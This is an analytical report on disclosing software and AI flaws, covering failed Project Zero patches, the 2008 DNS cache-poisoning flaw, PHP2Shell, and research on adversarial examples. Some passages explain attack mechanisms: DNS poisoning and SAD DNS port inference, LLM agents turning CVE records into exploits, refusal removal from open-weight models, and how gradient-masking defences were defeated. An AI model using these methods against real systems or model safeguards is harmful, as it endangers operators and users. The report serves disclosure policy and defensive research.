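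The developers changed every function that handled the entry this way so that each one was included in the tally. This also protected a function that moves between positions on the same page, which Glazunov's demonstration had not used. They explained the flaw in the notes to their change, added an automated test, and blocked scripts from running during the vulnerable operation. The patch was correct and comprehensive by Project Zero's standard.

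In October 2016, in a large change that was mostly about error handling, a developer also tidied up the history code so that it handed out the entry without counting the reference. Another change followed in December, touching 95 files. The developer who wrote it saw that no caller was passing on a counted reference any more, concluded that the page-position function didn't need one, and removed the protection. This brought back the flaw, which remained until January 2022, when Apple fixed it as a zero-day with essentially the same repair as in 2013.

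The old test did not catch the mistake because it used Glazunov's original route, which the extra protection from 2013 still blocked. A test of the other route would probably have failed as soon as the December change went in. Stone saw no easy answer to what the developers should have done differently, and thought nobody could realistically have reviewed every line of such large changes for security implications. The project's own records already contained a written explanation of the cause, but it could only have helped if the people changing the code in 2016 had known to look for it.

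### Would publishing the cause have helped?

The vendors in these cases could already find the cause, because they had the source code and often a detailed report. Project Zero (2019) says it sends the vendor a full technical description as soon as it reports a flaw, long before the public sees anything. When such a vendor blocks only the demonstrated route, it usually lacks the time, staff or incentive to analyze the cause. Stone's suggestions address staffing, incentives and the tension between patching quickly and patching thoroughly. A rule about publication would affect those only indirectly, by making a poor fix more embarrassing.

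Testing can reveal some failed patches without an explanation of the underlying mechanism. The existing proof of concept still worked after the September 2019 patch for Internet Explorer, so anyone who ran it would have seen that the patch had failed.

Cases where outsiders checked the fix provide a better argument for publication. In June 2020 Microsoft patched a Windows printing component that let a less privileged program control where data was copied in memory. Stone analysed the root cause and found that the patch had only changed how an attacker specified the locations, from addresses to offsets. She reported this in September with a working demonstration, and Microsoft released a more complete patch in January 2021. Glazunov found a similar gap in Chrome. Its developers had blocked a calculation that went wrong in certain loops, assuming that the loop's step size would stay the same.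 A program could change the step size partway through, so an attacker could revive the exploit by altering only a couple of lines.

These are good examples of what outside review can do, but Stone and Glazunov are experts who could work out a cause from the code and the patch. A published explanation would have saved them some time. It would matter much more to someone reviewing a closed AI service, who has neither the code nor the patch.

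Public knowledge of an earlier flaw didn't always help anyone find the next one in time, either. In 2014 a Project Zero researcher reported a memory error in FreeType, a widely used open-source font library. The developers added a check for oversized images, but placed it after a step that cut the image's dimensions down to smaller numbers. A huge image could therefore pass as a small one, and attackers exploited this in 2020. Stone points out that checking the original dimensions first would have prevented both flaws.

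Attackers learn from explanations too. Stone presented the related flaws of 2020 side by side partly to show that understanding one makes the next much easier to exploit. She had little doubt that studying Microsoft's font fix would help an attacker find the flaw in Apple's copy. Publishing a cause while variants remain unfixed is therefore risky, and it makes sense to do the variant analysis first.

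The evidence more directly supports requiring vendors to compare each fix with the root cause, preferably with the finder's help. Stone encourages vendors to show finders their planned patch early for this reason. Google also criticises finders, who often report a bug and never look at how the vendor fixed it. Vendors can share planned patches, and finders can check them, without telling the public anything.

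### When Project Zero publishes the details

Project Zero's disclosure policy is mostly about timing. In 2020 the team published technical details 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not the vendor had fixed it. Willis (2021) announced the "90+30" policy. If the vendor released a patch within 90 days, the team waited another 30 days so users could install it. If there was no patch by day 90, the team published immediately, although a vendor that was nearly ready could request a 14-day grace period. Willis acknowledged that the wait would make it harder for defenders to test patches and find variants quickly.

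Project Zero added an early notice, which it calls reporting transparency (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, the team publishes the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. This is meant to alert companies that build the affected component into their own products, since they are often slow to pass on a fix. A typical entry in Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025) shows only that the team reported something in Apple's "Image Codecs" on 27 August 2026, with a deadline of 25 November.

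On 13 November 2026 the team replaced 90+30 altogether. Under the new policy, which Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, sets out, details become public a fixed number of days after the report, regardless of when a patch appears. The period is 90 days now, 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028. There are exceptions for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, for details that are already public and for vendors who ask for earlier publication, and the team may still make rare exceptions for hardware. The effect depends on how fast the vendor is:

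| Patch released | Details public under 90+30 | Full 90 (now) | Full 60 (2027) | Full 30 (2028) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 50 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 83 | Day 113 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Not by day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |

For now, outsiders may have to wait longer for the details of a flaw that the vendor fixed quickly. But if a vendor still needs 83 days to patch a flaw in 2027, the details will be published more than three weeks before the patch.

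Silvanovich's main reason for the change is that attackers using language models can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so keeping quiet after a patch protects hardly anyone. That seems right, but this ability also weakens an older Project Zero argument, that publishing an unfixed flaw did little harm because turning a report into a working attack took so much skill. Publishing before a patch was also rare, having happened with 95 of 2,131 reports by July 2025. If models can now do much of the work of building an attack, publishing before a patch is more dangerous than it was. Vendors raised this concern, so the team is shortening the deadline in stages.

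The new policy also drops a rule about variants. Previously, if Project Zero found a variant of a flaw it had already reported, it added the details to the existing report, which might already be public, and set no new deadline. A vendor that had blocked only the demonstrated route could therefore see the next route published immediately. Now a variant will presumably get the same deadline as any other flaw. The team will still track whether fixes work and say when they don't, but a failed fix will no longer affect the publication date. The team was finding several flaws a week in products where it had once found a few a year, and could not keep negotiating with vendors over whether each one was fixed.

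## The 2008 DNS flaw: a fix released before its explanation

In the Project Zero cases, outsiders could often learn the cause of a flaw around the time the patch came out. In July 2008, by contrast, a large group of suppliers deliberately released a fix for a flaw without explaining how the attack worked. The flaw was in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.net into the numerical addresses computers use. Dan Kaminsky, the security researcher who found it, planned to explain it about a month later, but the details became public after 13 days.

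### How the attack worked

A computer that needs an address usually asks a server called a resolver. The resolver asks the server responsible for the domain, passes on the answer and keeps a copy in its cache for later requests. It accepts the first reply that looks right, so if an attacker's forged reply arrives before the real one, the resolver stores a false address and sends its users there. By 2008, people had known about this attack, called cache poisoning, for years.

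The main protection was a random 16-bit transaction number, which the resolver put in each query and required in the reply. Sixteen bits allowed 65,536 values, so an attacker needed 32,768 guesses on average, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008). The real answer normally arrived within a fraction of a second. The resolver then kept a copy and sent no more queries for that name until the copy expired, so an attacker who had not guessed the number in time had to wait to try again.

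Kaminsky found a way to avoid the wait. An attacker could make the resolver look up one non-existent name after another in the same domain, and each new name started a new race (Edge, 2008, *Details of the DNS flaw revealed*). The forged replies also named the attacker's machine as the server in charge of the domain, so winning a single race gave the attacker control of every name in it. Kaminsky could poison a cache this way in less than ten seconds.

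The fix added a second number to guess. A port is a number that tells a computer which program a message is for, and many resolvers picked one port at startup and used it for every query. Patched resolvers picked a random port each time. Suppose an attacker can deliver 100 forged replies before each real one. If there are *N* combinations to guess from, the chance of winning at least one of *n* races is

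1 − (1 − 100/*N*)^*n*

With 20 milliseconds per race, this gives:

| What the attacker must guess | Combinations | Races for an even chance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction number | 65,536 | 454 | 9 seconds |
| Number and one of about 16,000 ports | 1.1 billion | 7.4 million | 41 hours |
| Number and one of 65,536 ports | 4.3 billion | 29.8 million | 7 days |

The middle row is probably more realistic for a patched resolver, because other programs use or reserve many of the ports. A faster connection shortens all these times. Edge reports that the programmer Evgeniy Polyakov poisoned a patched server in under ten hours over a gigabit local network.

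### Thirteen days of silence

In *Responsible Disclosure*, Faber (2008) reconstructed the timeline for CERT, which coordinated the response. CERT heard about the flaw on 19 March, and on 31 March a small group met at Microsoft to agree on a solution. CERT then contacted about 150 suppliers. It first asked only which of them maintained their own DNS software, without giving details, and then sent a full technical account in a second message.

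The patches came out together on 8 July. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public. CGISecurity's *DNS Vulnerability Leaked By Matasano Security After Being Asked Not To* (2008) says he feared that their discussions would teach attackers the method. Some of his colleagues doubted that the flaw was new or serious. According to DNS-OARC, a research group for DNS operators, he gave sceptics the details in confidence on 9 July.

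On 21 July the researcher Halvar Flake published a guess at how the flaw worked, although he said he had done almost no work on network protocols. *Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked?* (natron, 2008), a mailing-list post, called the guess close but incomplete. The security firm Matasano, which Kaminsky had briefed, then posted the full explanation and quickly withdrew it, but by then people had copies. The secrecy probably contributed to the leak. Because the public advisory left out the method, Kaminsky had to persuade experts privately, and one of the firms he had told confirmed the guess.

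A working exploit appeared two days later in Metasploit, a public toolkit for testing attacks. Rapid7 (2008) defended the release by saying that several other people were already building exploits, and that administrators and suppliers outside the original group needed something to test with. On 30 July Faber's team had confirmation of real attacks. According to a press report cited in DNS-OARC's timeline, one of them poisoned an AT&T server and affected the person who wrote the first exploit.

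### Why the fix did not need a public explanation

Random ports make any attack that depends on guessing a reply harder, however the attacker sets up the races, so the suppliers didn't have to block Kaminsky's particular trick. Edge notes that Daniel Bernstein's DNS software had used random ports for years and that other researchers had recommended them. Because the fix was so general, it also revealed unusually little about the flaw. An ordinary patch changes the defective lines and so shows attackers where they are, but this one only made every query less predictable. Rich (2008), in *Dan Kaminsky Discovers Fundamental Issue In DNS*, reported on the day of release that attackers could not directly work out the flaw from the fix.

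Administrators could also check the fix without understanding the attack. DNS-OARC offered a test that showed whether a resolver's ports looked random. *Patching Nameservers* (Lendl and Kaplan, 2008) used ordinary query logs in Austria to tell which resolvers had the patch. In the Project Zero cases, by contrast, a reviewer often had to know the cause to see that a patch was incomplete.

The advisories of 8 July gave the public part of the explanation, including the key facts about the weakness, as Lendl and Kaplan point out. The current version of the CERT note names the short transaction number and the fixed port, and mentions very effective new ways of combining such defects. The note arguably gives a mechanism, since it predicts that random ports will cut an attacker's chances by several orders of magnitude. Faber describes Kaminsky's discovery as less a vulnerability than a new technique.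 So a rule requiring an explanation of the mechanism might have allowed Kaminsky to keep his method secret, as long as it didn't also require an account of how to exploit the weakness.

That partial explanation was useful. Many firewalls and routers rewrite the port on outgoing messages, and some replaced random ports with predictable ones. An administrator who knew only that a patch existed could have installed it and stayed vulnerable. The CERT Coordination Center warned about this, and Faber found that such devices affected 5–10% of the systems measured.

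### What the delay achieved

Faber concluded that the planned 30 days would have been long enough and that the leak caused attacks before people had finished patching. In his data on home users, the vulnerable share fell from 70% to 47% after the first weekend, and patching was nearly complete after a month. Servers were patched more slowly, and in one group the vulnerable share fell from 62% at the start to 25% a month later.

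The Austrian figures are less encouraging. A follow-up by Lendl (2008), also titled *Patching Nameservers*, classed 66% of busy resolvers as unpatched on 21 July, the day of the leak, and 62% on 27 July. Weighted by the number of queries, the unpatched share fell from 50% to 42%. His method counts a resolver as patched only after several days of good results, so the later figures are probably a little too high. Even so, most operators had not patched after two weeks of urgent but vague warnings and a public exploit. Prince (2008) reported in *One in Four DNS Servers Unpatched for Kaminsky Security Flaw, Study Finds* that about one in four DNS servers still lacked random ports by November.

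Secrecy therefore gave the quicker operators a head start, but it is hard to tell how much the others would have gained from another two weeks. Flake objected that the embargo only made sense if no attacker could find the flaw in the meantime, techpartner.news reported. His own guess strengthens this objection, because if someone outside the field could get close within two weeks, a determined attacker could have too. But nobody reported attacks before the leak, and the first confirmed ones came nine days after it.

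### Why the fix was only partial

Randomizing ports did not fix the underlying weakness, because a resolver still could not verify who had sent a reply. The CERT Coordination Center acknowledged that only a change to the protocol, such as DNSSEC's digital signatures, could completely prevent cache poisoning.

In 2020, *DNS Cache Poisoning Attack Reloaded*, by Man, Qian and colleagues, presented an attack called SAD DNS that made the port number much less useful as a defence. The 2008 fix assumed that an attacker had to guess the port and the transaction number together, which takes up to 65,536 × 65,536 attempts. With SAD DNS, an attacker can find the port first and needs at most 65,536 + 65,536 = 131,072 attempts in total, fewer by a factor of 32,768.

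An attacker could find the port by exploiting a limit that operating systems place on error messages. A computer normally sends an error when a message arrives at a closed port, but it sends only so many per second. An outsider can check whether that limit has been reached and infer whether one of a batch of ports was open. The researchers estimated that over 34% of open resolvers on the internet were vulnerable, and in most settings the attack took minutes. With permission, they also tested it on a working resolver that answered 70 million queries a day. PortSwigger reported that they afterwards took their code off GitHub to give operators time to fix their servers.

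A fuller explanation in July 2008 would probably not have prevented this. By 2020, Kaminsky's method had been public for twelve years, and experts had known all along that the fix was partial. The difficulty was deploying the complete fix, DNSSEC. Man and colleagues cite a 2017 measurement in which only 0.7% of .com domains had DNSSEC signatures, and only 12% of the resolvers that enabled DNSSEC checked them.

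The defence failed again in October 2025, this time because of a programming error. ISC's *Cache poisoning due to weak PRNG* (2025) describes a weakness in the random number generator of BIND, a widely used DNS program, that could let an attacker predict both the port and the transaction number. ISC knew of no attacks that used it. The finders included Amit Klein, who had recommended random ports before Kaminsky's discovery. Knowing a mechanism can guide a search for variants, as here, where someone who knows that the defence depends entirely on unpredictability knows to examine the random number generator.

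### AI agents that turn descriptions into exploits

In 2008 experts took two days to turn the leaked explanation into a working exploit. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, tested whether a language model could do similar work. They gave GPT-4 a terminal, a web browser and a few other tools, and had it attack copies of software with 15 known vulnerabilities. It exploited 13 of them (87%) when given the description from the CVE record, but only one (7%) without it. The researchers estimated the cost at about $8.80 per successful exploit. The other models they tested exploited none of the vulnerabilities.

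The gap suggests that the description mattered a lot, but the experiment was small, and the agent could search the web, so it may sometimes have found an existing exploit instead of building one. The descriptions were ordinary CVE text, which often includes little about the cause, so a few words about the affected component and the type of mistake were apparently enough. If so, publishing a normal CVE record and withholding only the mechanism still gives an agent much of what it needs.

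CVE-Genie, a system that Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) present in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, did this on a larger scale. Its agents collect the material linked to a CVE record, rebuild the vulnerable software, write an exploit and check that it works. CVE-Genie reproduced 428 of 841 vulnerabilities (51%) at an average cost of $2.77 per attempt. The material can include both the patch and the advisory, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

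By July 2026, an agent could find and exploit a flaw without being given a description of it. The security firm Searchlight Cyber gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra the source code of WordPress, the website software, and asked for an attack that needed no password. Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours* reports that the model found a flaw and used it to take full control of the server in just over ten hours, for about $25. This is a selected success with no matching count of failures, so it doesn't give a new success rate to replace the 7% from 2024. But that figure no longer describes what the best models can do with source code.

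Searchlight Cyber withheld the details over a weekend so that site owners could upgrade. Its *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026) acknowledges that two other teams, Calif and Hacktron, reproduced the whole attack in that time. WordPress is open source, so anyone could compare the upgraded code with the old code.

| Case | Description available | Code available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
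| Flake, 2008 | Advisory without the method | Patches | Nearly correct guess in 13 days |
| Fang and colleagues | CVE text | No patch supplied | 13 of 15 exploited |
| Fang and colleagues | None | No patch supplied | 1 of 15 exploited |
| CVE-Genie | CVE text and advisories | Source code and often the patch | 428 of 841 reproduced |
| WordPress, finder | None | Source code, no patch | Full attack in about ten hours |
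| WordPress, other teams | News of the flaw, no details | Old and upgraded source code | Full attack within a weekend |

None of the six rows isolates the effect of the patch, and they also differ in model, target and year. A proper test would give the same agents the same flaws with the description alone, the patch alone, both, or neither. Most plausibly, a description helps mainly by showing an agent where to look, and a visible patch can do the same, as Project Zero assumed when it set its publication dates. Once an open-source patch is out, withholding the explanation probably hinders defenders about as much as attackers.

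With most AI services, by contrast, outsiders see only a change in behaviour when the developer retrains a hosted model or adjusts a safety classifier. The mechanism of a flaw could therefore stay secret for longer, as Kaminsky's was meant to.

### The PHP leak of October 2026

PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, was a harder test of secrecy in the autumn of 2026. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that researchers had found several bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit. Calif then used AI to build working exploits. Although the bugs were already partly understood, the maintainers acted only when someone demonstrated an attack.

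*What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) describes the more serious of the two flaws. When a web request exceeded PHP's memory limit, PHP immediately abandoned whatever it was doing, and its clean-up code could then treat half-built data as complete. An attacker who chose the right moment could take control of the server. The PHP security team opened its advisory on 27 August, and the repair eventually touched 390 files because so much of the code relied on the old behaviour.

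The secret came out on 20 October, two days before the planned release. Screenshots spread, and *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Calif published a video of its exploit by mistake. PHP brought the patches forward to 21 October. Secrecy may have failed even earlier, since *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports exploitation attempts on 17 October. It is unclear whether those attackers had inside information or had found the flaw themselves.

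For about a day, administrators had alarming news without a reliable explanation, and much of the advice was wrong. The most common recommendation was to switch off a setting, which helped only with the other flaw. For the main flaw, the official stopgap was to remove the memory limit, so that an attacker could no longer trigger the failure predictably. Daubois did not see this stopgap in any of the public write-ups. Removing the limit sounds like bad advice to anyone who doesn't know the mechanism, and this is the clearest case here of defenders needing an explanation to act correctly.

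The damage seems to have been limited. Mass activity began soon after the patches came out, but Whittaker judged that the world had largely avoided a wave of website hacks. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported 24 compromised firewalls and a breach it linked to Chinese hackers. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

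The PHP embargo kept a flaw secret while developers wrote the fix, whereas Kaminsky's silence after 8 July protected people who had not yet installed an existing fix. Secrecy is much easier to justify before a fix exists. The eight-week embargo gave the PHP team time for a very large repair, and publishing the cause in August would have exposed sites that had no patch to install.

### Warnings and proofs that hide the method

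In early December 2026, US officials urged a faster move away from some current cryptography because of unpublished discoveries. The Record (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* that the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cybersecurity agency said the discoveries were separate from results Anthropic had published that week on newer, lattice-based cryptography.

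The warning resembles the one in July 2008, but DNS operators had a patch they could install in minutes and a test to confirm it worked. Replacing cryptography can take years, and an organisation that doesn't know which methods are affected, or how badly, will struggle to decide what to replace first. Outsiders also have to trust the officials' judgement.

A zero-knowledge proof can reduce the need for trust because it lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose a finder knows an input that makes a program leak memory. The finder breaks the program's run on that input into many small calculations and commits to every value in a way that hides it but prevents later changes. A checker then randomly tests whether the calculations fit together. The finder's answers contain added randomness, so they reveal nothing about the input. If a cheat could pass one round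 of tests with probability 1/2, the chance of passing 40 rounds would be 1/2⁴⁰, less than one in a trillion.

In *Cheesecloth*, Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023) built zero-knowledge proofs of flaws in real software, including the Heartbleed flaw in an old version of OpenSSL. These were demonstrations on flaws that were already public. In March 2026, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues used a zero-knowledge proof in an actual disclosure, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*. They published new estimates of the quantum computer needed to break the cryptography that protects Bitcoin, and used the proof to support those estimates while keeping the quantum circuits secret.

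Such a proof would have answered the sceptics of 2008 without a private briefing. It could also show that an attack still works after a patch, which would pressure a supplier without revealing the attack. But a developer who has only the proof learns that an exploit exists and nothing about its cause. The proof would also be harder to use for AI systems, because checking it requires an agreed program and an exact rule that the attack breaks. A hosted model's weights are secret, and people often disagree about whether an answer is harmful.

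### When publication helps defenders more

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to compare these cases by weighing how much a publication helps people who want to cause harm against how much it helps people who want to prevent it. The help to attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The help to defenders depends on whether they would otherwise have lacked the knowledge, how much effort they will put into a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to spread.

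On this test, the case for publishing the details of Kaminsky's flaw after a short delay was fairly strong once the patches were out. Attackers were likely to work out the method soon, an effective though partial fix existed, and the main problem was getting people to install it. Before the patches, the test favoured secrecy, because attackers could have used the method at once and operators could have done little about it.

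Shevlane and Dafoe, writing about AI research in general, warned against simply adopting the preference for openness in software security. Developers can often patch a software flaw easily, but some misuse of AI exploits things that are much harder to change, such as people's willingness to believe a convincing fake. More disclosure does not help defenders much if they have no good way to respond.

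How well the DNS comparison applies to a vulnerability in an AI model depends on who controls the copies of the model. The developer of a hosted model can update it for everyone at once, so no copies stay unpatched for weeks as the Austrian resolvers did. This removes one reason for keeping the method secret after a fix. Variants of the attack that the fix doesn't cover are still a risk, which is presumably why some companies require secrecy from participants in their AI bug bounties.

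Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are a harder case. Research explaining how models refuse requests has also helped people remove refusals from open-weight models. A developer can release a more robust version, but people can keep using the old one, so delaying publication protects only unreleased models.

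## Defences against adversarial examples: fixes published without an agreed cause

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, the input is a picture and people cannot see the change. Unlike Kaminsky, who knew why his DNS attack worked and chose to wait before explaining it, the researchers who published adversarial examples in December 2013 did not know why theirs worked. The field still has no agreed answer, but researchers have proposed many defences, so this is a good case for seeing how fixes turn out when nobody has established the cause.

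### The discovery

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a classifier give a chosen wrong answer. They found tiny changes that made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". On handwritten digits, random noise that made the images hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, while far smaller deliberate changes reduced accuracy to zero.

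Researchers now more often fix the size of the change and look for the worst result. Let *x* be the picture, *y* its correct label and *L* the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker looks for the change *δ* that achieves

max *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*), with no pixel value changed by more than *ε*

A common limit for small colour pictures is *ε* = 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale of 255.

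Most surprisingly, the same altered pictures often fooled other networks, even ones trained on entirely different data. Other developers therefore had reason to think that their own systems were vulnerable. Szegedy and colleagues carefully documented the conditions under which the failure occurs, but could say little about its cause. They described adversarial examples as lying in "pockets" that random sampling rarely finds, and thought that these blind spots depended on the training data "in a non-obvious way".

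### Many small changes that add up

A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, still called the cause a mystery, and proposed a simple solution to it. A linear model multiplies each number in its input by a weight and adds up the results, which we can write as *w* · *x*. If an attacker adds a change *η*, the score becomes

*w* · (*x* + *η*) = *w* · *x* + *w* · *η*

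An attacker who can change each number by at most *ε* raises the score most by adding *ε* to every number with a positive weight and subtracting *ε* from every number with a negative one. With *n* numbers and weights of average magnitude *m*, the score rises by *εmn*. The combined effect therefore grows with the size of the picture, even though each number still changes by only *ε*.

For example, a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If every weight has size 0.01 and the attacker changes each number by 0.007, the score rises by about 10.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.03.

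Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers make neural networks nearly linear because this makes them easier to train. If so, an attacker should need to calculate the slope of the loss only once to know how to change every pixel. They tried this on a network that read handwritten digits. The changes were visible but left the digits easy for people to read, and the network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

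This explanation helped attackers by giving them a faster way to make adversarial examples than the earlier method, which had needed a slow search for each picture. It also helped defenders, because developers could now produce the examples quickly enough to include them in training. A network trained this way misclassified only 17.9% of adversarial examples. Training with random noise instead made almost no difference.

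However, the attack's success is weaker evidence for the linear explanation than it looks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that explanation by examining how networks behave between a normal picture and its adversarial version. If the explanation were right, the networks would be linear between the two, but they were less linear in that direction than in a random one. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, add that attacks work better when they recalculate the slope after each of many small steps than when they take one large step. In a linear network, the extra steps would not help. The arithmetic does explain why linear classifiers are vulnerable, so linearity is probably part of the answer.

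### Patterns that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that networks make these mistakes because they have learned real patterns in the data. They define a feature as any quantity *f*(*x*) computed from a picture *x*. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero, which means it helps to predict the label. It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each picture. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use any feature that helps, including ones that people cannot see and attackers can easily reverse.

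To test this, they took CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and chose a new class at random for each picture. They altered each picture slightly until an ordinary classifier put it in the new class, then changed its label to match. A person would see, for example, a dog labelled "cat" and conclude that the label was wrong.

They then trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on normal ones with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they replaced each class with a fixed wrong one, so that everything a person could see in the training pictures pointed to the wrong answer. The classifier still got 43.7% right. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that help to tell cats from dogs.

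This is the most convincing single experiment on the question, but it shows only that such features are one cause. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, noting that another researcher, Nakkiran, had built adversarial examples that use none of these features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) makes the same objection and calls such cases "adversarial bugs".

### Too many features in too little space

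More recent explanations concern the network's internal features. Networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Features then have overlapping directions, so activating one slightly activates others. Normally only a few features are active at once and the interference stays small. But an attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features so that their interference adds up in the feature the attacker wants to change. The arithmetic resembles the linear argument, with features in place of pixels.

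Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether networks are vulnerable because of superposition, which means representing more features than they have units. In toy networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 units, increasing superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, and training them on adversarial examples reduced superposition. They had no way to set the amount of superposition in a real network, so in ResNet18, an image classifier, they could test only the effect of robustness on superposition, which they measured indirectly. They conclude that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and possibly the main one.

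Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, got closer to what this report calls a mechanism. They calculated the best attack from the arrangement of features in small artificial networks and compared it with the attacks that a standard search found. The cosine similarity between the calculated and found attacks was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random changes score about 0. They could also explain why attacks on one network work on another. As the arrangement of features in different networks became more alike, the share of attacks that worked on both rose from 5% to 98%.

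The evidence from realistic image classifiers is less direct, partly because the researchers built a narrow layer into most of them to force superposition. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), cautions that a formula for the attack does not establish superposition as the cause.

### Where the question stands in 2026

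Salvatore and colleagues write that researchers have reached no consensus on the cause of adversarial examples, but they propose their own explanation. They studied the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to one class, such as "cat". A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and for an ordinary network this set varies in about 3,060 dimensions, while real pictures of cats vary in only about 20. If the "cat" set fills almost the whole space, any picture is close to some image that the network classifies as a cat. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had sets with fewer dimensions. In the most robust networks, the sets for a few classes had nearly as few dimensions as real pictures, but most still had far more. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show whether the larger sets cause the vulnerability or only accompany it.

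*The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) reports strong evidence that higher-resolution images are easier to attack, but leaves open whether the cause is geometry, the data or the networks themselves. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists at least half a dozen proposed causes and investigates one more.

Some of these explanations may be parts of one answer. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), training on adversarial examples makes a network drop its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to represent and needs less superposition. On an artificial dataset where the researchers knew which features were non-robust, the network dropped exactly those. Combining explanations seems more promising than looking for a single correct one, but researchers are still far from agreeing on a cause for real systems.

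A rule requiring an established cause would therefore have blocked the 2013 paper and, read literally, would still block it today. A weaker rule that accepted any reasonable explanation would have delayed publication by about a year, until the linear explanation was available. The main assumption of that explanation later failed a direct test. Under either rule, other developers would have learned later that their systems were vulnerable, and work on defences would have been delayed.

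A disclosure rule that covered only reports about particular products would exempt the 2013 paper as a scientific finding about a whole technology, but that distinction is hard to apply. The two jailbreaks that CERT/CC reported in 2025, for example, worked on named products and also seemed to reveal a general weakness of unknown cause. Findings like these are the ones other developers most need to hear about, and they may well be the hardest to explain.

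### Why seven defences seemed to work

By 2018, researchers were publishing defences that appeared to withstand the strongest known attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine of them in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, all accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients. The paper's new attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly.

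An attacker uses the gradient, which is the slope of the loss, to work out which way to change each pixel. A defence can make the gradient useless without removing any adversarial examples. Some of the seven defences processed the picture in abrupt steps that have no gradient. Others added randomness, so that the gradient was different each time, or used calculations so long that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control. Athalye and colleagues recovered a usable gradient, for instance by approximating the abrupt steps with smooth ones or by averaging over the randomness.

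| Defence | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Input transformations | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Cascade adversarial training | 16% | 15% |

The rows use different datasets and limits, so the useful comparison is between the two figures in each row. Cascade adversarial training is one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and its much lower figure held up.

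Thermometer encoding is the most relevant of these to a disclosure rule, because its designers started from a published causal explanation and still built a fix that only looked effective. The designers, who included Goodfellow, wanted to break the linearity that he and his colleagues had blamed in 2014. They replaced each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer, so that on a ten-level scale 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, which gives an attacker no slope to follow. Once Athalye and colleagues had worked around this, thermometer encoding alone gave no measurable protection. Combined with adversarial training, it left 30% accuracy, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone.

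Adversarial training, the other defence that held up, needs no theory of why adversarial examples exist. The developer chooses the network's weights *θ* to make the worst case as good as possible on average:

min over *θ* of the average of [ max *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ], with *δ* limited as before

Adversarial training requires only a good method for finding bad inputs. It is far from a complete fix, since an accuracy of 47% means that the model still gets more than half of the pictures wrong. It also gives limited protection if an attacker uses a different kind of change from the one used in training.

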